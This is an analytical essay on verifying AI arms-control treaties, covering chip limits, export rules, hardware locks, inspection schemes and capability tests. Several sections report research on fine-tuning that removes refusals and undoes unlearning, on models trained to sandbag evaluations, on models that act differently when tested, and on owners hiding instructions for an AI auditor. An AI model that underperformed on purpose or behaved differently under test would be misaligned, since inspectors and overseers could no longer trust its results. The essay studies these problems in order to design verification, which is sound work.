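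Yuan and Long's example is the HTX-301, a chip from the Taiwanese company Skymizer. A card with eight of these chips has 512 gigabytes of memory but does only about 29 trillion operations a second, 3 percent of an H100's speed. It can hold DeepSeek-R1 and generate about 16 tokens a second for one user. Yuan and Long put the card's price at about $19,000, compared with $350,000 for the eight H100s they consider the minimum for that model. Skymizer helped them with the configurations and prices. The speeds are ratings and estimates, so real performance may be worse.

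Yuan and Long don't consider whether the HTX-301 could train a model. The backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass, so a chip that can multiply matrices and write the results to memory can probably train a model if somebody writes the software. Training on the HTX-301 would be slow, though. Matching one H100 would take about 34 cards, which together would cost roughly 15 times as much and draw roughly 16 times as much power.

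That is a real handicap, but a government could overcome it by using more chips, whereas adding more aircraft without bomb bays wouldn't let it drop a bomb. Scher and colleagues' ban begins at 10^24 operations. About 2,150 cards running at half their peak speed could do that many in a year, and they would cost some $41 million. Slow links between the cards would raise the cost, perhaps by a lot. A run of 10^26 operations would need a hundred times as many cards and cost over $4 billion, so the handicap does more to prevent very large runs.

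A chip that is good at generating text can also be good at training. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that generates text exceptionally fast. By Yuan and Long's figures, it does as much arithmetic as about 126 H100s, and companies have trained models on it.

A designer could build one model's weights permanently into a chip's wiring. The chip would have nowhere to store new weights, so no number of these chips could train a different model. This would be the functional difference that a functionally related observable difference (FROD) requires, but an inspector would still have to examine the circuits to confirm it. The owner would have to buy new chips for every new model.

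Large companies would resist even the milder kind of specialisation. Yuan and Long estimate that running DeepSeek-R1 on the HTX-301 costs about $12 per million output tokens, compared with $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s serving thousands of users. A treaty that required everyone to use chips like the HTX-301 could raise a large service's costs more than fortyfold.

### Nvidia and the export rules

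The United States has treated advanced chips differently from others since October 2022, when it restricted their export to China. The rules measure a chip's arithmetic performance by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, so its TPP at eight bits is about the same.

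Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures. The slower links were inconvenient, but good engineers could work around them.

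A year later, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision covered more countries and replaced the old criteria with simpler ones, dropping the condition about links and adding one about arithmetic per square millimetre of chip. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

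The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory and faster access to it. American officials unintentionally encouraged Nvidia to build a chip especially good at generating text. The H20 is still an ordinary Nvidia processor that can train models, only more slowly. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

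Export officials can impose controls without warning. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said it introduced the 2022 controls quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, which would give every party time to stockpile chips or redesign them.

In January 2026 the government raised the threshold considerably. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Previously, they presumed they would refuse such exports. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900, both fall below the new limits. This time officials seem to have chosen the limits to fit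 these chips.

The rule also makes it harder to design a chip specifically to qualify. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared are eligible, so a manufacturer gains nothing by creating a new one just under the limits. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. These are sensible precautions, and a treaty could copy the first two. But exporters submit to the tests because they need a licence, and China would have no such reason to send chips from its own factories to an American laboratory.

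The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts chips according to who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s, with linked data centres counted together. It suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to keep these customers' computing separate.

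The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The chips that run these systems could also train a language model, so an official checking the exemption would have to look at the customer's work as well as the hardware.

### Sixteen H100s

Scher and colleagues concluded that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Their draft agreement instead counts every chip that could train or run AI models, whatever the owner says it is for. Outside monitored facilities, the combined capacity of such chips in one place or on one fast network is limited to that of 16 H100s.

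The limit of sixteen H100s is a compromise. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would own them. The chips would take about four years to reach the banned level, or two with eight-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would be willing to set a lower limit, perhaps eight, but small clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

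The original draft's limit counted only arithmetic and fast connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how somebody could get around it by spreading a training run across many small sites connected over the internet, each below the limit. The agreement already banned this, but if inspectors found one site, the owner could claim it was an innocent small cluster. MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site could then hold fewer chips, so a secret run would need more sites and more staff, and would be easier to discover. MIRI bases this on a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

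The added memory limit would catch some of the hardware least suited to training. Nvidia's RTX Spark, a processor for laptops and small desktops announced in June 2026, has up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Eleven laptops with that much memory in one office hold 1,408 gigabytes, so on a literal reading they would have to move to a monitored facility, although together they do only about as much arithmetic as one and a half H100s. Three of the eight-chip HTX-301 cards would also exceed the limit, though together they do less than a tenth of one H100's arithmetic.

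The definition uses the broad term "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", the expensive kind stacked beside the processor in most data-centre chips. If the limit covered only high-bandwidth memory, the laptops and the HTX-301 would be exempt, but a future training chip with ordinary memory might be too. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, and which kinds of memory to count would be one of the harder questions to settle there.

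The same difficulty affects the monitoring of factories. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily recognise current AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, and suggest starting by monitoring the few companies that make the memory. The HTX-301 doesn't use this memory, and is made with an older process that many more factories can run.

Their draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips. That makes sense for chips that could train models, but it might also stop engineers from developing a better inference-only chip, even though such a chip would help the agreement. The technical body would need to make an exception for that research.

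### Slow cables

Monitors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. If several servers train the 8-billion-parameter model together, each may have to share 16 gigabytes of corrections at every step. That takes about five seconds at 25 gigabits a second, the network speed in MIRI's definition, and about 0.02 seconds over the links inside an H100 server. But if two servers split the model to generate text, they need to exchange only about 8 kilobytes per token. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that slow cables could allow inference while preventing training, at least with 2025 methods.

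An inspector can see a cable and test its speed, which makes this one of the more observable differences in AI. But a technician can replace a cable in minutes. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips, so the draft restricts research into those methods.

Slow cables would also make some inference more expensive. Many leading models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many parts. The cheapest way to run one is to spread the parts over dozens or hundreds of chips with fast links. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million tokens on a single H100 server at a speed comfortable for users, about 80 times as much as on a large cluster.

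### Locks

A chip can be restricted by leaving out a part, which nobody can then restore, or by adding a lock, which somebody with the right key or enough skill can open. Most proposals for *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, features of a chip that report on its use or restrict it, are closer to locks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing AI chips with a second processor that checks their work against agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Treaty partners could update the rules without replacing the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computation a training run used, or where the chips were. It leaves many questions about how to build such chips for further research.

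This kind of lock could be much more precise than leaving a part out of the chip. It might let a company run any model but stop a training run at 10^24 FLOP, which limiting the speed of a single chip cannot do. The owner would also keep a fast, general-purpose chip.

Nvidia tried a simple version of this in 2021, when it sold a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by the following year outsiders had found a way around the limiter on later cards. A treaty lock would have much stronger protection, but it would have to withstand governments rather than cryptocurrency miners.

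Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing good mechanisms would take two to five years, assuming that governments might secretly try to break them but would fear getting caught. Weaker versions might take only months. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress, so they still expected development to take two to five years. Chips would then have to be built or modified to include the mechanisms, which they hope would take one or two years if monitors already knew where the existing chips were. Until then, their draft relies on on-site inspectors, and chips that can't be monitored well enough must stay off.

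The two sides must also trust whoever makes the lock. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, so China would have reason to fear that Nvidia had built in a secret way to spy on China's chips or disable them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks of this kind in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such risks.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows for chips that the agreement's Executive Council can disable remotely if it can't verify compliance. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and its decisions need consensus, so on a literal reading either country could veto an order to disable its own chips. Engineers could avoid the veto by making chips that stop working unless both countries regularly renew their permission, but then each country could shut down the other's data centres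 by refusing to renew it.

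## Can a permitted AI system be upgraded into a capped one?

Restrictions built into chips don't change the models themselves, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. A model that lacks a capped ability today may therefore have it next week. The ABM Treaty's negotiators similarly worried that air-defence missiles could be upgraded to stop strategic missiles, so in Article VI they banned both giving them that capability and testing them against strategic missiles. Whether either ban could work for AI depends on how hard it is to give a model an ability it lacks.

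A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, try to remove the relevant knowledge after training (*unlearning*), or leave the relevant material out of the training data from the start (*data filtering*). All three safeguards should prevent a user who asks a forbidden question from getting a useful answer, but some last much longer than others.

Researchers measure durability by training the finished model on the missing subject and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability. They are mostly concerned with *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Several teams use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

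### Refusing and forgetting

Refusals are the easiest to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant full and convincing help. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. A refusal therefore leaves the ability in place, much like the software lock on the imaginary bomber.

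Unlearning often seems only to hide the knowledge it is meant to damage. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that further training recovered more than 88 percent of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed.

People who design these safeguards also tend to overrate them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of papers that often reported that the safeguards withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training (a step is one adjustment of the weights). When other researchers attacked the best safeguards, several hundred steps were enough to defeat them. A treaty body would be unwise to rely on durability tests run by a system's owner.

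### Data the model never saw

Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8 percent of the main training set. Those models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about biological threats.

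O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it made no difference to the filtered models.

"Resisted" doesn't mean the ability could never come back. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same result that up to 305 million tokens restore the lost performance. They estimate that this would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available.

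Later experiments mostly support the ranking. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) further trained their models on about half a million tokens. In models with 800 million parameters, this reversed most of the unlearning but much less of the filtering. Filtering also held up better in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, although half a million tokens is less training relative to a larger model's size. Roland and colleagues expect that more training would partly restore the ability even in filtered models.

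Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, withheld medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by filtering the training data or by unlearning. Reversing this in the largest model took 1.5 times as many tokens after whole documents were filtered out as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after individual medical words were filtered out.

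A developer can also combine filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, at every fiftieth step of the original training, pushed the model away from predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the results were:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to catch up |
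|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression tripled the number of tokens in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and multiplied it by 20 in the largest. This trend is promising, but it comes from only four model sizes, all small.

These token counts are far below the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions that required particular facts. They had also trained their models on far more text, so the filtered ones had more to learn before they matched the unfiltered ones. No single number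 of tokens undoes filtering, and a treaty would have to specify how to measure whether filtering has been undone.

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model more reliably than it stops the model from using that knowledge when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An army could likewise add its own manuals to the prompt.

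An ability is also harder to withhold when permitted work depends on it. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medicine somewhat weakened biology, the nearest permitted subject, though much less than it weakened medicine. Roland and colleagues warn that two abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap a lot. A developer could probably build a good programming assistant without most of virology, but not without the programming skills needed to break into computers.

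### Half an hour on sixteen chips

Further training costs very little compared with the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. For O'Brien and colleagues' model, 300 million tokens would take:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

| Training or limit | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Undoing Glarou and Jaggi's suppression in their largest model | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| Training O'Brien and colleagues' model on 300 million more tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 |
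| Restoring the withheld ability in Maiwald and colleagues' largest model | Up to 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Draft agreement: monitoring begins | 10^22 |
| Original training of O'Brien and colleagues' model | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Draft agreement: limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 |

The original training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model falls in the monitored band, so inspectors would have seen its data and could have confirmed that the developer had filtered it. The owner could then train the model on the missing subject with about 1/1,800 of the original computation, without having to tell anyone. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could do this training in about half an hour.

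Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10^23 FLOP for a different purpose, which was to help prevent large modifications to existing models. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they expect many of the weights to be public. They don't think anyone can stop people from using those models, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible. For example, the limit would forbid a very long run of reinforcement learning meant to make an old model much more capable. It can't keep a particular subject out of a model, because adding a subject takes thousands of times less training than the limit allows.

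Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this. To catch the run of 1.2 × 10^19, the drafters would need a threshold of about 10^19, which a single H100 can reach in under six hours. Inspectors would then have to deal with a huge number of hospitals, companies and universities that adapt models for ordinary work.

Larger models may take more compute to upgrade. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size. In the case that needed the most compute, this took between 4.1 and 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP at 650 million parameters and between 14 and 24 × 10^18 FLOP at 3 billion, which still costs under $80. If the compute needed kept rising in proportion to size, it would reach the monitoring threshold only in a model with more than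 a trillion parameters. Among their smaller models, it rose faster than size, so a smaller model could reach the threshold, but they trained each model only once and used only one design.

Maiwald and colleagues also left out the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for proteins, since most of the sequences are public. For other subjects, finding the data might be the main obstacle for a private group that has downloaded a model. It would be less of an obstacle for a government, which is the party that matters for a treaty, and no obstacle for a government that still had the documents it had filtered out.

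If negotiators want to cap a specific kind of knowledge, it is safest to assume that a model already has any such knowledge its owner could add without reporting it. This would extend the type rule from what a machine can do now to what it could do after a cheap upgrade. But it would cap a great many ordinary models, much as a literal reading of Article VI would have outlawed most air-defence missiles.

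### Banning the test

An agreement could instead ban the steps by which an owner gains the ability and finds out that it works. The owner would promise not to train or test a permitted model on capped tasks. Under a version of the type rule, a single violation would make every copy of the model, and any model derived from it, count as capped.

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. It restricted American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scientists in other countries could estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves, but the two governments argued for years about the accuracy of the estimates, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990.

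Testing a model has no comparable effect outside the building. An army could test whether a permitted model can break into a computer network by building a mock network and letting the model try. The UK's AI Security Institute runs tests like this to measure the risk. One of its mock networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and no model managed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Processing 30 million tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about half the computation for the further training in the earlier example. The test is also inference, so the chips' power use would probably look much like it does when a model writes code for a customer.

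Inspectors in a monitored data centre might find the test questions, the mock network or the records of the test, and an employee might report the test. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting tests of weapons that the owner has to test outdoors or at sea. But an army could easily use the small number of chips it may keep outside monitored facilities to test a model that only produces text or code.

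A ban on training for capped tasks would be just as hard to enforce. The same few chips would be enough for the training, and the only direct evidence would be the data, which the owner could delete afterwards.

A literal test ban would also forbid useful work such as AISI's, which tests models for dangerous abilities so that governments and developers can prepare for them. The negotiators would need an exception for safety tests. That could lead to a worse version of the ABM Treaty's dispute over range-safety radars, because the same test of an AI system could serve both safety and military purposes.

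### What a failed test proves

Another option is to require inspectors to test each large model on a set of capped tasks and to count any model that passes as capped. Passing is good evidence that a model has the capability, because it is hard to succeed at a long and difficult task by accident, but failing is much weaker evidence that a model lacks it. Several studies from the past year suggest that testers often underestimate what models can do.

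One reason is that the tests stop too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of up to 12 leading models in programming, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several of these fields, and newer models reached higher scores when the budget was large. A test with a fixed budget can therefore become more misleading as models improve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a plateau.

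A test can also be too easy to measure a model's limits. In another set of AISI tests, where the longest task would take a person about 12 hours, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time, even with a small token budget.

The tools and instructions a tester gives a model also matter. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that on some tasks tools and instructions made much more difference than the version of the model.

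Those mistakes were unintentional, but under a treaty an owner would have a reason to make a model fail. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide abilities during tests. A second team spent 160 hours of work trying to identify those two and classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging the three others. After another 80 hours, during which it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

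Although the second team lost, training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging. This distinction wouldn't always matter for a treaty, because if a model can do a capped task after training on one example, it is reasonable to count it as capped whether or not its owner meant to deceive anyone. Taylor and colleagues caution that models sandbagging for other reasons may be harder to bring up to full performance than the ones in their experiment, which all came from the same original model.

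Models may also change their behaviour without any action by their owner. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about Bengio and colleagues' report, says that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for inspectors to train a copy of the model as well as question it. Further training changes the model, so it can expose abilities that no test of the unchanged model would reveal. Inspectors would need the owner's permission to do this, which is much more access than being allowed to type in questions.

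### How much weight should a test carry?

The best argument for test-based rules is that a rule about potential capability would cap almost everything. If a few dollars' worth of training can add a subject, such a rule would cover most models that can learn the subject, including the hospital's. A rule about demonstrated capability is at least based on something that happened, and both sides can examine the record. A test-based rule could also limit what an army is willing to rely on, because an army that has never run a model on a long attack doesn't know how large a token budget the model needs or how often it will fail. The Soviet Union would have had a similar problem with an air-defence missile it had never fired at a strategic target.

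Lack of testing is much less of a handicap for an AI model than for a missile. An interceptor gets one chance to hit a warhead, whereas an attacker can run a model against a real network a thousand times and needs only one success. The first demonstration of a superintelligence's abilities might itself be a disaster. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit models' abilities than the computation used to train them, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

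The case against a test ban is stronger for abilities that consist of text or code. A ban could still be useful for AI in large weapons, since an army would want to try them outdoors before trusting them. For everything else, tests are more useful for adding models to the capped list than for keeping them off it. A pass could count permanently, but a failure should count only if the inspectors used a large token budget and some further training. A failure should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because better tools and larger budgets may let the same weights pass next time.

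## Can inspectors confirm a hidden difference without learning secrets?

To test a model properly, an inspector has to run it for a long time and perhaps train a copy of it. A government that allowed this would give a rival's officials access to some of its most valuable software. American inspectors at Soviet missile bases had an easier job because a neutron detector could count the warheads in a canister without anyone opening it. AI inspectors would need a similar check that confirms a difference hidden in the weights, data or code and reveals almost nothing else.

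### The price of access

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove a state's compliance can also threaten its security. As Daley explains their argument, access that reassures one side may also reveal the other's weaknesses, which could be exploited in a later crisis or war. Two states might therefore fail to agree on a limit that both prefer to an arms race and intend to respect, because one needs more access than the other can safely give.

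The problem is worst when satellite images don't show enough and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

A data centre can be even harder to inspect without learning secrets. Suppose a company uses half of a building's chips for a chatbot and rents the other half to an army for analysing satellite images. To check a cap on training, inspectors might count the chips, map the connections between them and record how busy they are. They would then also know how much computing power the army could call on in an emergency, which resource would run short first, and how the company organises its training runs. The company could move the army's work to another building, but the other side would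 then want to know what the chips there were doing.

The cost of monitoring could greatly affect how long an agreement to pause AI development lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries that pause development and monitor each other. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would advance faster and faster, and deterring it would take more and more monitoring. In the paper's main example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start.

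Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposed secrets added an equal loss for each government, the agreement in the example would never begin. The example is illustrative, so the direction of the effect matters more than the number of months.

### Commit, sample and rerun

Several proposals would let inspectors check a job that they never see. The basic method has four steps:

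1. The operator saves the job's code, its training data and regular copies of the partly trained weights. It keeps these files but gives the inspectors a signed hash of each one, so it can't change a file later without the inspectors finding out.
2. The inspectors pick some stretches of the job at random.
3. The operator loads the files for those stretches into a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks the files against the hashes, repeats that part of the training, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.
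4. The computer reports a pass or a fail, and nothing else leaves the room.

An operator who has to hand over the hashes before the inspectors choose which stretches to check can't prepare honest files for those stretches alone.

The imaginary driving model from earlier had 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion training items. If its developer saves a copy every billion items, the run is divided into 10,000 stretches. Each copy takes about 128 gigabytes, so all of them take about 1.3 petabytes, which a large data centre can easily store. Repeating one stretch takes 4.8 × 10^19 operations, or 100 minutes on sixteen H100s.

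If the developer faked 100 of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 300, or 3 percent of the job, would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one fake. Repeating those 300 would take sixteen H100s three weeks.

The method is much weaker against a small violation. For example, the 300 million tokens that might restore filtered-out knowledge to a model would easily fit into one stretch. The trusted computer could scan all the declared data for forbidden material, but the developer could declare harmless data in its place for that stretch. Only repeating that stretch would expose the swap, and 300 random picks have a 3 percent chance of including it.

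Repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept a close match, and a dishonest operator can try to exploit that tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker and four colleagues published in 2025, warns that an operator might pass off made-up results as real, so inspectors would need further tests to catch them.

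Baker and colleagues also describe how two rivals might both trust one computer. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate it so the owner couldn't rig the result. The owner would control the room around it, block radio signals, supervise the operators and make sure nobody left with a storage device.

Some researchers want to avoid shared computers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, relies on repeating computations and cross-checking the results. Both sides would have to trust only analogue components that they can inspect. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Inspectors would also need evidence that the declared jobs ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting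 this evidence by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, could eventually replace some of this equipment. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer could commit to a model's weights and prove what loss the model has on a public text. An auditor could then check a perplexity limit like the one OpenAI suggested without holding the model. But the developer could still have made the score worse on purpose, or be using a different model from the one it committed to.

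*Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a less resource-intensive record of a training run, based on hashes, that any inspector can check. But the inspector needs the run's complete starting state. Sharing that state is harmless if training starts from random numbers, but it exposes the model if training starts from a secret one.

### What would a pass prove?

A pass is good evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared weights. If the trusted computer also shows that the data are all road recordings, and the run started from random weights, the model cannot have learned law or chemistry. Inspectors should always repeat the first stretch of training to check the starting weights. Otherwise a company could start from a general model, as Waymo did with EMMA, and declare only the driving data it added.

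This is much better evidence of narrowness than anything visible from outside the building. The trusted computer could also test the model and report whether its scores exceeded a limit, but the owner may have trained the model to score low on purpose. The training data are harder to fake, because training on them has to reproduce the model's weights.

Military purpose is much harder to check. The computer could search the training data for pictures of tanks, but an army can also use a commercial model that was not trained on military data. Inspectors would then have to sample what people use the model for, and the army would have to commit to hashes of its prompts and the model's answers. Even one honest answer about whether a cluster does military work would give a rival useful information.

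A pass also proves nothing about jobs the operator never declared. To rule those out, inspectors have to show that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time and that there are no hidden chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone leave a wide margin for hidden work. Reruns can narrow that margin. Someone can also carry a finished model out of the building and fine-tune it on a few chips elsewhere.

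### Forty questions

Answering a question such as "Does this program contain a way around the treaty?" requires reading the code and making a judgment, because repeating a computation can't settle it. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives this job to an AI auditor running in a sealed part of a processor. The auditor can read the owner's files but can give the inspectors only four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

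Each answer is one of four options, so it reveals at most two bits of information, and a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer-science papers, treating the code as secret. The auditor checked five properties of each paper's code, such as whether it implemented the system in the paper, and could tell when he had given it code from the wrong paper.

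The 80-bit limit protects a large model very well. A trillion weights at two bytes each contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so stealing them this way would take 200 billion sessions. Short secrets are less safe. Rowstron says one session leaks too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could leak up to 320 bits. A treaty would need to set a limit on the total number of questions as well as on each session, and let the owner refuse some questions.

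The owner could also cheat by hiding instructions to the auditor in the files. Rowstron can't prevent this, so his system keeps a tamper-proof record that would expose the trick later. But the owner keeps the full record unless, for example, a court orders the owner to produce it, and no court could easily force the United States or China to do so. The prototype also sends parts of the code to an outside AI company's model, because the models that fit inside the sealed processor are less capable. China would be unlikely to agree to that if the company were American.

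### How ready is any of this?

Baker and colleagues want several methods to back each other up. Between them, the methods have to establish that the declared work really happened, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large data centres are hidden. A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so inspectors can't make up for a poor search for hidden chips by repeating more of the declared work. The report describes six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points:

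| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Current versions can probably be hacked |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | Needs development |
| Sensors and reruns | A trusted computer repeats samples, while sensors look for undeclared work | Needs development |
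| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Already exists |

The chips' built-in security features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but they have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Owners might have to replace chips with hardware flaws, and four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but both parties wanted the tests to work.

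Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. That seems optimistic for the three that rely on people, because a government that could keep a small, loyal team quiet might defeat all three at once. Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to very large jobs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes that governments strongly want an agreement but that some will use all their resources to cheat. It calls a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order" and predicts that most of the methods it covers will need years of research. The quickest of the more advanced options is a secure processor attached to each existing chip, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years.

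Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless hopeful, because inspectors who are allowed into data centres can often do without the missing technology. These inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But governments that do military work in the same buildings have the most reason to keep inspectors out, so relying on access replaces a technical problem with the one Coe and Vaynman identified.

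The most ambitious plan comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford. They would install simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The shared site would analyse the evidence without revealing it. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume bad conditions:

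- Developers can train large models across many small sites.
- Better methods quickly reduce the computation that a given ability needs.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

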